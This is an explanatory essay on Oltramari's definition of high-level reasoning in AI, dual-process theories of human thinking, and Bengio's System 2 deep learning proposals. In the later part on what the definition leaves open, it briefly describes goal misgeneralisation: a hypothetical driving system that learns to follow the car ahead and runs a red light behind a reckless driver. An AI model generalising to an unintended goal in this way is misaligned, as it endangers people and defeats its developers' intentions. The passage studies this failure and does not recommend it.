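# High-level reasoning in AI systems: generalising from experience and behaving robustly in novel situations

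## What the definition says

*Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (Alessandro Oltramari, 2023) defines high-level reasoning as the ability to generalise over knowledge gained from experience and to behave robustly in novel situations. Oltramari treats this ability as a basic human skill that people use in ordinary conversation as much as in complicated decisions. He calls it common sense when it concerns everyday objects and their interactions.

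AI researchers had some need for a definition. As late as 2024, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the field often left "common sense" and "reasoning" poorly defined and used them differently from ordinary speech. Oltramari himself left high-level reasoning undefined in *Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Systems* (March 2023), naming only tasks that typically require it, such as understanding language and making decisions in complex scenarios. The definition he added later is based on how a person's or machine's current situation relates to its past experience, and it names no tasks.

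In a companion journal paper, *A Path Towards High-Level Reasoning Through Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, he calls this a "working definition" and says it is "loosely inspired" by System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate thinking.

### Some terms from machine learning

For a machine, "experience" mostly means training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a *model* as a computer program that takes an input and does a task with it, such as predicting a value, sorting items into classes or producing new text. Programmers *train* most of today's models rather than writing them rule by rule. An algorithm runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. The *training distribution* is the pattern of cases from which those examples came,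 and a case is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different pattern. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of scored test tasks that researchers use to compare models.

A *language model* is a model trained on large amounts of text for language tasks such as answering questions or translating. It writes by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding or penalising its outputs, which makes rewarded kinds of output more likely.

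A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual training process. The model often starts by learning to imitate worked solutions that people wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards solutions that human judges prefer or that a program can verify. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models, since a computer can mark a very large number of attempts without human help.

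Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers to a riddle, adapted from real AI responses. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then forced each clue to fit. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

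### The phrases and the wine bottle

As an illustration, Oltramari writes that if someone throws a bottle of red wine against a concrete wall, even children can say with certainty that the bottle will shatter and the wall will be wet and stained red. They can also infer more broadly that a fragile material is typically badly altered or destroyed when it hits a hard surface.

A child who answers has probably never seen anyone throw wine at a wall, so the situation is *novel*. But the child knows that a dropped glass breaks, spilled juice runs, and red drinks leave marks. This is the *knowledge acquired via direct or mediated experience*. The direct experience is seeing drops and spills at home. The mediated experience presumably comes through other people's words and pictures, though Oltramari does not explain the term.

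To get from these facts to the answer, the child has to *generalise*. They have to form a rule about fragile things and hard surfaces from broken glasses and plates, then apply it to this bottle and this wall, where the hard surface is upright and the object arrives sideways. They need another rule, about coloured liquids, to predict the stain. Finally, they have to combine the two rules to work out that the bottle will break and release the wine, which will turn the wall red.

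The example illustrates *robust behaviour* least well, because it contains only one question and one answer, but it is easy to extend by varying the question. The answer should stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as a tiled floor in place of the wall or a different wording. It should change when the details matter, since an empty bottle leaves no stain and a plastic one may bounce. In the journal version, Oltramari has the bottle hit the wall after a "forceful" throw, which suggests how much the right answer depends on details that the first wording left out. His other example, the student driver, fits the phrase better. After limited training, a student learns to handle a car safely and adapts to situations that no lesson covered, so robustness there describes how the student drives over many hours.

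The definition includes "mediated" experience, which covers nearly all of a language model's experience, since it consists of text that people wrote. Elsewhere in the 2023 paper, Oltramari argues that the flexibility of such models extends only to patterns in text, which are "biased interpretations of the real world", and not to the world itself. But under his own definition, having learned about bottles by reading is not enough to disqualify a model. A critic has to show, with evidence about the model's behaviour, that what it learned fails to carry over to new cases.

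### How AI looked in 2023

Oltramari thought he had such evidence. In 2023 he wrote that state-of-the-art systems did not have the ability, and that language models conversed fluently but still made trivial mistakes. His main example is a request to name a vegetable about as big as your head, which comes from ProtoQA, a benchmark of everyday questions. An early language model offered broccoli, cucumber, beet and carrot ahead of pumpkin, cauliflower or cabbage. (The model was GPT-2 according to one of his papers and GPT-3 according to the other two.) ChatGPT gave plausible answers to the original question but often failed when the wording changed, for instance from "about as big as" to "comparable to". Oltramari concluded that the model could not generalise across different phrasings of the same question.

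This evidence was thin even at the time. He does not report the number of trials, and in the March paper he calls the errors "anecdotal". One of his rewordings, "about the same shape", changes the meaning of the question. The claim also softened within the year, from ChatGPT "fails" on the reworded question in March to "often fails" in the later papers. An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence objected that all the references supporting his criticism of language models predated 2023 and "may not be valid any more".

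His complaint about machine vision and driving was better founded. Image-recognition models found objects accurately when the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, but published experiments had shown that small alterations to an image could significantly reduce accuracy. Driving systems also got worse outside their training data, which Oltramari gave as one reason why autonomous cars had not fulfilled their promise. Much has changed since. Waymo's driverless taxis had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Two months later, *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (The Innovation Insights, 2026) reported success on a conjecture about the prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

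### What the definition leaves open

Whether achievements like these amount to high-level reasoning depends partly on how novel the situation has to be, and the definition has no scale for novelty. Oltramari's examples range from a reworded question about vegetables, which is new only in its wording, to an unseen traffic scenario, which may be new in substance.

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) offers one possible definition of reasoning, which is breaking a problem into its basic components and recombining them in ways that carry over to entirely new problems. For example, a system that has learned how rain affects traffic, and separately how traffic affects delivery times, should be able to estimate how rain affects delivery times. If a model learns from multiplications of two- to four-digit numbers and then handles numbers of five to seven digits,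 its success on unseen inputs is useful and far from trivial, but the paper still classes this as an "in-domain" problem. The wine bottle example meets the paper's definition because the child combines a rule about breaking with a rule about staining. The reworded vegetable question does not come close, so passing it shows little, though failing it is quite damaging.

Novelty also depends on the learner. The bottle question is new to most children but probably not to a language model trained on a large part of the internet, where many stories describe bottles breaking against walls and Oltramari's papers now give the answer. A correct reply from such a model shows little about its ability to handle novel situations until someone establishes what its training data contained.

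"Robust" is also vague about degree, since Oltramari does not suggest how often the system may fail. The word tends to blur two properties that Bengio and colleagues separate. Their glossary defines reliability as consistent performance of the intended function under the conditions for which a system was designed, and robustness as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. Oltramari seems to want some of each, with the system continuing to do its job safely under conditions its designers did not foresee.

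One can at least put numbers on the matter. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes two measures. Write κ(· | x) for the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next word after the text x, and let t be any change to the text that preserves its logic, such as a faithful paraphrase. The model is approximately invariant if

distance( κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε

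for every such change, where ε is a small number. The distance is total variation, which runs from 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. If a model gave "pumpkin" a probability of 0.7 after the original vegetable question and 0.2 after a paraphrase, the distance would be at least 0.5. Stability is not enough by itself, since a model that answers "broccoli" to every version is perfectly stable. So Højer adds that where a rule of logic leads from x to a conclusion y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ again small.

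The acceptable failure rate depends on the stakes. One error in a thousand would be excellent for answering questions about vegetables but terrible for a self-driving car at a junction. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing techniques could reduce the failure rates of AI systems, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

Højer doubts that good scores on his measures would show reasoning. He thinks they would show only that the model's probabilities are stable. He starts from the usual definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. A language model maps a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next word, and training pushes those probabilities towards the ones in the training text. This objective doesn't enforce rules of logic, so any logic in the output reflects regularities in the data. He prefers to call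 the process "inference", in the statistical sense. However, his premise about training fits ordinary language models better than reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can reward an answer for being correct rather than for resembling the training text.

Kempt and Lavie reach the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. Reasoning models solve problems by imitating a person thinking out loud, testing the reasoning paths they produce and correcting themselves along the way. Kempt and Lavie therefore consider this simulation a form of reasoning, even without a full understanding of the concepts involved. They add that it is brittle, because the models lack common sense and grounding in the physical world. Oltramari's definition requires high-level reasoning to be robust, so simulated reasoning could be real reasoning without being high-level reasoning.

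The definition's wording emphasises behaviour over process. By contrast, *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of what language models can do, defines reasoning as deriving and evaluating inferences of several kinds, such as deductive, causal and analogical. A student who works through a familiar syllogism is reasoning by that definition, but has not yet shown high-level reasoning by Oltramari's. But Oltramari also cares about process. He prefers systems designed to copy the mechanisms of human cognition to language models, which engineers build to produce human-grade linguistic behaviour. He argues that observers can only ascribe cognitive properties to language models.

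The most sensible reading is probably that a system's behaviour decides whether it meets the definition, and its process is evidence of how it would behave in untested situations. That evidence matters because nobody can test every novel situation in advance, and knowing how a system reaches its answers is one of the few grounds for expecting the next one to be right.

Finally, the definition does not specify a goal. Oltramari's student driver learns to manoeuvre a car *safely*, so that example includes one, but a machine may learn a different goal. Bengio and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for a training failure in which a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data but generalises wrongly to new data. For example, a driving system trained only on roads where following the car in front was always safe might learn simply to follow the car in front. On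 an unfamiliar road, it might skilfully steer around obstacles it had never met, but follow a reckless driver through a red light. It would have generalised from experience and behaved robustly in a novel situation while pursuing a goal that nobody wanted.

It is also unclear whose wishes should count. Misalignment is the broader term for AI behaviour that conflicts with human intentions, values or norms. Bengio and colleagues point out that it can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For example, a passenger who is late for a train and a pedestrian at the crossing may want different things from the same car.

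## Fast and slow thinking in people

Oltramari based his definition loosely on System 2, the slow half of a *dual-process theory*, which is any theory that divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Most adults, for example, can say what half of $100 is without any sense of working it out, but for 17 × 16 they have to go through several steps and remember the results along the way. Psychologists disagree about whether two distinct kinds of mental process produce these experiences. Their evidence on how well slow thinking copes with novel problems matters more for Oltramari's definition.

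### From a card puzzle to Kahneman

*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) traces dual-process theories of reasoning to the 1970s and 1980s. One early source was a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

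The answer is A and 7. The 7 must be checked because an A on its back would break the rule. The 3 can be left alone because nothing on its back could break it. Only around 10% of people get this right. Most choose A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions. Wason and Jonathan Evans found in the mid-1970s that people who made this mistake defended it by appealing to the logic of the puzzle. This suggested that a quick, unreflective process had picked the cards and that conscious reasoning had only justified the choice afterwards.

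In 1996 Steven Sloman proposed a version of the idea in which associative and rule-based thinking run side by side, so that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Keith Stanovich listed about a dozen such theories in 1999, and 23 by 2004. He also introduced the neutral labels "System 1" and "System 2", which Kahneman later made famous. In studies from the late 1990s and an influential 2000 article, Stanovich and Richard West reported that people with higher intelligence test scores were more likely to solve reasoning puzzles as logic or probability theory requires, and less likely to give the most popular answer.

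Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the theory. In his version, fast thinking supplies an answer by default and slow thinking sometimes corects it. People often don't make the effort to think slowly, and answer an easier question instead of the hard one. Evans and Stanovich also think that fast thinking supplies the default answer. They object to Sloman's view that the two kinds of thinking run side by side, because people don't have the mental resources to think slowly about every decision.

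Stanovich eventually dropped his own labels, "System 1" and "System 2". "System 1" sounds like one system in the brain, but it covers things as different as emotional reactions, inborn abilities and skills practised until they become automatic. He and Evans now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Their 2013 paper became the second-most-cited paper that Sage journals published that year, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024).

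### Working memory and cognitive decoupling

Earlier authors had listed many contrasts between the two kinds of thinking. Evans and Stanovich defined Type 2 thinking by just two connected features. It needs *working memory*, the small mental store that holds information while people use it, and it involves *cognitive decoupling*, the ability to reason about a supposition without confusing it with a belief.

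For example, someone who sees a glass wine bottle flying towards a wall can ask what would happen if it were plastic. They have to keep the imaginary bottle apart from the real one, work out that the plastic one might bounce, and still believe that the real one will shatter. Keeping two versions of a situation apart uses working memory, which is why the two features go together. Evans and Stanovich think that decoupling makes thought experiments and planning possible, and that other animals have very little of it.

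Type 1 processes are *autonomous*, meaning they start when their trigger appears and run without controlled attention. For example, fluent readers can hardly avoid reading a word they see in their own language.

Evans and Stanovich treat the other items on the lists as typical correlates, so Type 2 thinking is usually, but not always, slow, conscious and rule-based. They also reject the popular idea that slow thinking is correct and fast thinking is biased. Fast thinking does well in what they call benign environments, where a person has had plenty of practice with cues that are still reliable. It does worse in hostile ones, such as a supermarket laid out to make shoppers spend more. Slow thinking can also go wrong, for example when someone uses it to look for reasons to keep a belief.

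### Belief bias

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked participants whether each conclusion necessarily followed from its premises. The arguments varied in whether they were valid and whether their conclusions were believable. The table shows how many participants accepted each kind of argument as valid, across three experiments.

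| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

One of the invalid arguments was: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive, yet 71% accepted the conclusion, which happens to be true. Another argument of the same form ended with "some millionaires are not rich people", and 10% accepted it. So believing the conclusion raised acceptance by 61 percentage points. Logic also had an effect, since people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not they believed the conclusion.

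These figures don't show that two kinds of process are at work, because someone with a single kind of thinking could also feel torn between a rule about logic and one about plausibility. Evans and Stanovich concede this, and rely instead on experiments that interfere with slow thinking by giving people little time or making them memorise something else at the same time. Under this interference, logical accuracy fell and belief bias grew, as one would expect if the logical answer needs a good deal of working memory and the belief-based one needs little. If the interference had just made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and both logic and belief should have had less influence on their answers.

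People who can reason logically don't always do so. In a 2010 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants with higher cognitive ability suppressed their belief bias only when specifically instructed to reason logically.

### The bat and the ball

In the most famous puzzle in this literature, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of participants got it right.

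On Kahneman's account, those 32% should think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves. Wim De Neys and his colleagues tested this by asking for two answers. Participants give the first within a few seconds while remembering a visual pattern, which leaves little time or working memory for deliberation. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem that used this method. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reports that in such work, people who are right in the end were often right the first time. It also cites a large study of many classic reasoning problems, in which restrictions like these on time and memory lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

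These results are strong evidence against the idea that a correct answer to a tricky problem must come from deliberation. De Neys attributes the correct hunches to practice. Adults have met the relevant rules many times at school and in daily life, so rules that once took effort have become automatic.

Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, show how fast this can happen. They gave 62 people 50 versions of the problem, each with different content. One version said that a building's residents have 340 dogs and cats in total, with 300 more dogs than cats, and asked for the number of cats. The correct answer is 20, but 40 is tempting. Participants had five seconds to give their first answer, and the researchers never told them whether their answers were right.

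Of the 62 participants, 38 (61%) mostly gave the wrong answer throughout, even with unlimited time. They were evidently paying attention, since participants' first answers to easy control questions were right 97% of the time. Another ten began with wrong answers and then suddenly saw the solution, always before the twentieth problem. The remaining 14 got their final answer right from the first problem.

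Of those 14, only five had the right answer as their first hunch. The other nine started out wrong and corrected themselves after thinking. After one or two such corrections, their hunches were usually right too. So most of the 14 needed deliberation when the problem was new within the experiment, but they soon solved it by intuition. The group is small, and some of the early success may have been memory, since 17 of the 62 participants recognised the original puzzle and knew its answer. Still, the pattern fits De Neys's explanation well, and it suggests a larger role for slow thinking in novel situations than his headline finding does.

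The method is also open to doubt, because some people may be able to deliberate a little in five seconds. De Neys admits that no experiment can rule this out, because dual-process theorists have never specified how many seconds or how much mental load separates intuition from deliberation. His best reply is that shorter deadlines and heavier loads typically left the results unchanged.

### Do the features belong together?

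Many critics have attacked the long lists of features said to distinguish fast from slow thinking. Keren and Schul (2009) asked whether the paired features really occur together, and called the evidence for two systems insufficient. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) pointed out that six yes-or-no features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two of these would ever occur if the features always came in two matching sets. Evans and Stanovich answer that no specific theory they know of makes such a strict prediction. They say they need only one feature that cleanly separates the two kinds of thinking, and that the others can vary.

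Melnikoff and Bargh added to the criticism of dual-process theory in 2018. They argued that nobody had shown consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability to correlate with one another, and that there were good reasons to think they don't. A practised typist, for example, intends to write a word but is barely conscious of where each finger goes. Five dual-process theorists, among them De Neys, Evans and Stanovich, replied that their theory doesn't require the features to correlate and could be based on a single dichotomy.

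Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature can't support a theory if it correlates with nothing else, because it then yields no predictions. They also pointed out that the five theorists, in their own papers, kept describing Type 1 thinking as fast and undemanding and Type 2 thinking as slow and laborious.

The point about predictions is correct, but it doesn't refute the 2013 version. Evans and Stanovich do predict correlations under stated conditions. They predict that a memory load should reduce logical accuracy on problems where intuition suggests the wrong answer, and it does. But such effects are often modest, as in the drop from 62% to 52%. In their 2018 reply, the theorists conceded more than they needed to, and Melnikoff and Bargh are right that many people outside the debate still take the tidy lists as fact.

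A more awkward objection is that both kinds of thinking depend on working memory. Conway-Smith and West (2023), in *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, start from a general blueprint that many computer models of the mind share. In it, even an automatic habit is an if-then rule that responds to the contents of working memory, so the two kinds of thinking differ mainly in degree. Evans and Stanovich seem to waver on this point. They list "does not require working memory" as a defining feature of Type 1 processes, but elsewhere they write that these processes make "minimal demands" on it. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, concluded that their model looks much like the single-process theory they reject.

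Cognitive decoupling is probably a safer basis than working memory for distinguishing slow thinking from fast. Reasoning about a plastic bottle while looking at a glass one involves something that habits don't, even habits that use a lot of working memory. But experimenters can add a memory load much more easily than they can observe whether a person is decoupling, so most of the evidence concerns working memory.

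### What happens when a problem is new

People who write about AI often present slow thinking as the part of the mind that deals with novelty. For instance, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists "novel problem-solving" among the functions of System 2. Psychologists have encouraged this view. A 2014 paper by Stanovich's group, quoted by Melnikoff and Bargh, says that Type 2 processing lets people solve many novel problems "with great accuracy".

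In their more careful 2013 paper, Evans and Stanovich write that people facing a novel problem often get an intuitive answer quickly and easily, but that the answer may be inappropriate if they lack relevant experience. Slow thinking takes over only when "difficulty, novelty, and motivation combine". People are also less likely to reconsider an answer they feel confident about, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

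De Neys offers a formula for when deliberation begins. He needed one because older theories had a circular answer. They held that people start to deliberate when their intuition conflicts with the result of deliberation, but nobody can detect that conflict without having deliberated already. He proposes that the conflict is between intuitions. Let I₁ and I₂ be the strengths of two competing intuitions, each between 0 and 1. Uncertainty is then

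U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation begins when U passes some threshold. If the intuitions have strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, U is 0.9 and the person will probably stop and think. If a problem is so unfamiliar that it prompts no intuition at all, both strengths are 0, U is 1, and deliberation is the only option left.

A new problem can look familiar. Suppose someone sees the bat-and-ball problem for the first time, and "10 cents" comes to mind with a strength of 0.8 and no competing answer. U is only 0.2, so they answer without deliberating. The formula is a sketch, and De Neys doesn't estimate these strengths from data, but it explains why novelty is a poor trigger for slow thinking. People respond to how unfamiliar a problem feels, and the most dangerous new problems may feel familiar.

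Even when people think hard, they may not use what they know. The classic evidence is *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), which used a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

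Before they saw this problem, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. He can't send his whole army down one road, so he divides it into small groups that attack along many roads at once. The story contains everything needed to solve the medical problem, with the fortress in place of the tumour and soldiers in place of rays.

The Pressbooks textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy* covers this work and a 1983 follow-up. It reports that about 10% of people solved the medical problem unaided and about 30% solved it after reading the story. With a hint to use the story, between 75% and 92% succeeded. Bauernschmidt later repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped significantly.

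The hint tells people only that something they have just read is relevant. Gick and Holyoak divide the use of an analogy into noticing the connection, matching up the parts and applying the match to the new problem. Most people managed the matching and applying once they had the hint, so noticing was evidently the main obstacle. More deliberation probably wouldn't have removed it, because people can only deliberate about what comes to mind.

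Transfer isn't always this rare. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and computer programming often use worked examples as guides to new problems in the same subject. People transfer spontaneously much less often when the problems come from different fields and look different on the surface. In Raoelison and De Neys's study, participants who worked out the trick applied it at once to problems about dogs, cats and everything else, because the wording made it clear that the problems were alike. But most participants never worked it out, even after 50 attempts.

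### How much of the definition the psychology supports

The research gives good support to one idea behind the definition, that people can suppose things they don't believe, work out the consequences and sometimes reach an answer that no habit would have given them. This ability is useful in novel situations, and a heavy memory load weakens it. Researchers still dispute whether it belongs to a separate type of thinking, but the definition doesn't depend on the answer.

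The case for equating this ability with generalising from experience is much weaker. People also generalise when they think fast, as the correct hunches about dogs and cats show, and a child who predicts that the wine bottle will shatter may not deliberate at all. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants had a general solution in memory but failed to apply it to a new case. Generalising seems to need both quick recognition to bring up the relevant knowledge and slower thought to adapt it to the case.

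The support is weakest for robustness. Slow thinking is optional and easy to disrupt, and people often use it to defend the first answer that came to mind. Oltramari calls high-level reasoning a basic human skill, and it may be in everyday matters. In the laboratory, though, people often fall short of his definition, so it describes their best reasoning more accurately than their usual reasoning.

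Most people failed when tested on carrying a solution from one field to another, so the same failure in a model doesn't by itself set it apart from them. A fair comparison between people and models also has to report whether anyone gave a hint, since a one-sentence hint raised the human success rate from about 30% to at least 75%.

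## From slow thinking in people to deliberate reasoning in machines

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, began to model machines on conscious thought several years before Oltramari did. He works on *deep learning*, the branch of machine learning that trains large networks of simple units arranged in layers. These networks had become very good at perception, and Bengio wanted to know what they would need in order to reason.

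### Thoughts with only a few parts

A brain holds a vast amount of information at any moment, but a conscious thought contains very little of it. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposed giving a neural network the same restriction. (A *prior* is an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data.) The network first turns its observations into a large internal state, hₜ, where t stands for the time. A component called an attention mechanism then selects a few elements of that state to form a small "conscious state":

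cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

Here C is the selecting component, cₜ₋₁ is the previous thought, and zₜ is random noise, which lets the network produce different thoughts about the same situation. Bengio uses "conscious" to mean only that information is available for attention and verbal report, and leaves aside whether anything feels it.

He expected the restriction to push the network towards useful concepts. Suppose a pile of blocks is about to collapse. Predicting every pixel of the next few seconds of video is hopeless, but it may be easy to predict whether the blocks will fall off the table. A thought with only a few parts can yield a reliable prediction like this only if those parts are concepts such as "block" and "table".

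The 2017 paper suggests toy experiments but reports none, and it leaves open how to train the selecting component. A network rewarded only for accurate predictions would pick things that are trivial to predict but useless.

The first version doesn't mention Kahneman. Bengio added the link to System 2 when he revised the paper in December 2019. That month he also gave a talk called *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. He now described the successes of deep learning as System 1 tasks, such as recognising a dog in a picture or sensing that a move in the board game Go is good. He classed reasoning, planning and imagination as System 2 tasks, which people carry out in conscious steps they can describe. In slides from 2021, Bengio labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "DL 2.0".

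### "High-level" as a property of concepts

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives the most detailed version of the programme. Goyal and Bengio use "high-level" to describe variables that people handle consciously and can therefore usually put into words, such as whether someone is hungry or where a ball is, whereas Oltramari uses it to describe a kind of behaviour. Their boundary is loose, since people can also talk about a single odd-coloured pixel.

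An *inductive bias* is a learner's built-in preference among rules that fit its data equally well. Every learner needs one. If the data pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, doubling fits, but so do infinitely many rules that pair 4 with something other than 8. Only a preference for simple rules, or something like it, favours 8. Goyal and Bengio think that deep learning already has some good biases and should borrow more from conscious thought. The table lists their main proposals, with examples mostly from their paper.

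| Proposed bias | Example |
|---|---|
| High-level variables are causes and effects | Altitude affects temperature, but temperature doesn't affect altitude |
| Changes in the world start with one or a few variables | Someone locks a door in a maze and leaves the rest as it was |
| Knowledge is general and applies to many instances | Anyone who is hungry looks for food, not just John |
| Each piece of knowledge links only a few variables | "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" |
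| Useful causal chains are short | The car won't start because someone left the lights on last night |
| Expectations and goals combine with the senses at every stage of perception | Expecting a chair helps a person recognise one in a dark room |

Together these biases should separate what stays the same in a new situation from what changes. Goyal and Bengio illustrate the difference with two equations. E = mc² relates energy to mass, and they expect it to hold whatever else happens in the world. By contrast,

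GDPₜ = 1.05 GDPₜ₋₁ + noise

describes an economy that grows by about 5% in each period. It may fit one country's boom years very well, but it would fail after a banking crisis. Accuracy on data from the boom can't reveal this weakness, because the equation is accurate there. A learner would have to prefer rules that describe causes, or see data from more than one period.

### The argument in four steps

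The reasoning behind this programme comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. People generalise well to situations outside their past experience.
2. They do it by slow, conscious thinking.
3. Slow thinking generalises because of certain features, such as working with a few causal variables at a time.
4. So machines need those features if they are to generalise as well as people do.

How well people generalise depends heavily on the situation, and Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem showed how badly they can do it. Goyal and Bengio use more favourable cases, in which someone states a new rule or a familiar activity changes slightly. For example, a driver who hears about a new traffic rule can follow it at once, if awkwardly. Goyal and Bengio add that generalising makes sense only when the new situation shares enough structure with earlier ones.

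Goyal and Bengio's main illustration of slow thinking is also about driving. On the usual way home, a driver can chat with a passenger, but at a roadblock they have to concentrate and may ask the passenger to be quiet. This shows that new situations often require attention. However, the driver still steers and brakes by habit, so attention alone doesn't get them home. Goyal and Bengio accept that slow thinking relies on fast thinking for much of its work, including coming up with candidate solutions to a problem. The second premise is therefore true only if it means "partly by slow thinking".

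It is harder to show which features of slow thinking help. Goyal and Bengio suggest that evolution may have kept working memory small because useful knowledge links only a few concepts at a time. But a small memory could also simply be a limitation. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) ask whether a related trait, that people can work on only one complex problem at a time, is "a bug or a feature".

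The GDP equation also counts against some of the proposed features. Like E = mc², it is easy to put into words and links only two variables, yet it generalises badly. The causal requirement seems to matter most, and it has some experimental support. Goyal and Bengio describe a 2019 simulation by Bengio's group with two variables, A and B, in which A caused B. One model learned to predict B from A, and another learned the reverse. Both could fit the original data equally well. When the researchers changed how often each value of A occurred, the model that predicted B from A adapted faster. Its advantage was clearest after about 10 to 30 new examples, and with enough data both models recovered completely.

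That last detail weakens the conclusion that machines need these features. Goyal and Bengio repeat another researcher's description of inductive biases as "training data in disguise", meaning that a learner with weaker biases can compensate with more data. They also acknowledge that even good biases may help less on very large datasets. Early in the paper they call larger datasets and more computing power "insufficient" without additional biases, but at the end they list scaling up neural networks as another way to close the gap with human thinking.

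Booch and colleagues make the more modest claim that if researchers identify the causes of human abilities and build those causes into machines, the machines *may* gain similar abilities. The premises support this claim and give researchers a good reason to try the features, especially where data are scarce, but they don't rule out other ways to produce those abilities.

### Three proposed designs

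The designers disagreed mainly over how much structure a machine should learn for itself. Bengio wanted it to learn nearly everything. According to AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021), he described a network that his team had divided into modules. Units within a module are fully connected, but the modules are only sparsely connected to one another and communicate through attention. The designers choose this layout, and training determines what each module does.

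Two years later, Bengio and Hu's *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* proposed a larger division, between a *world model* that stores knowledge and an *inference machine* that uses it to answer questions. In Go, the world model needs to hold only a few rules, but choosing moves like a champion takes a very large network. A language model uses the same network for both jobs. Bengio and Hu thought this encouraged an overcomplicated picture of the world, which would explain some failures in new situations. Separating the two would also let the inference machine practise without limit by training on questions put to the world model.

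Oltramari preferred to start with ACT-R, a structure that psychologists had already built. It is a *cognitive architecture*, a computer model of the permanent mechanisms of the human mind. It has modules for perception, movement and memory, and each passes information through a small buffer. A central module compares the contents of the buffers with a set of if-then rules. Several rules may match, so ACT-R scores each for usefulness and carries out one at a time.

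Oltramari gives the example of a car that has power but won't start. A useful rule would be to check the spark plugs if the engine holds compression and the fuel system works. He would connect ACT-R to neural networks and a store of explicit facts. The networks would process images, sounds or text and pass the patterns they find to ACT-R's perception. The store would exchange information with ACT-R's memory, and a logic program would derive further facts from the stored ones. The facts would also help train the neural networks. He expects this to be efficient because ACT-R's own rules are poorly suited to logical reasoning.

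This design makes it easy to see why the system recommended checking the spark plugs, but the system must be given the right rules or learn them. According to Oltramari, researchers who build agents with language models object that cognitive architectures depend on handwritten rules and so work only in narrow, closed settings. He calls this a partial account and can point to ACT-R models of driving, flying and defending computer networks, but people built each one for a known task. The objection is serious for a design meant to handle novelty, because the spark plug rule doesn't help with an electric car.

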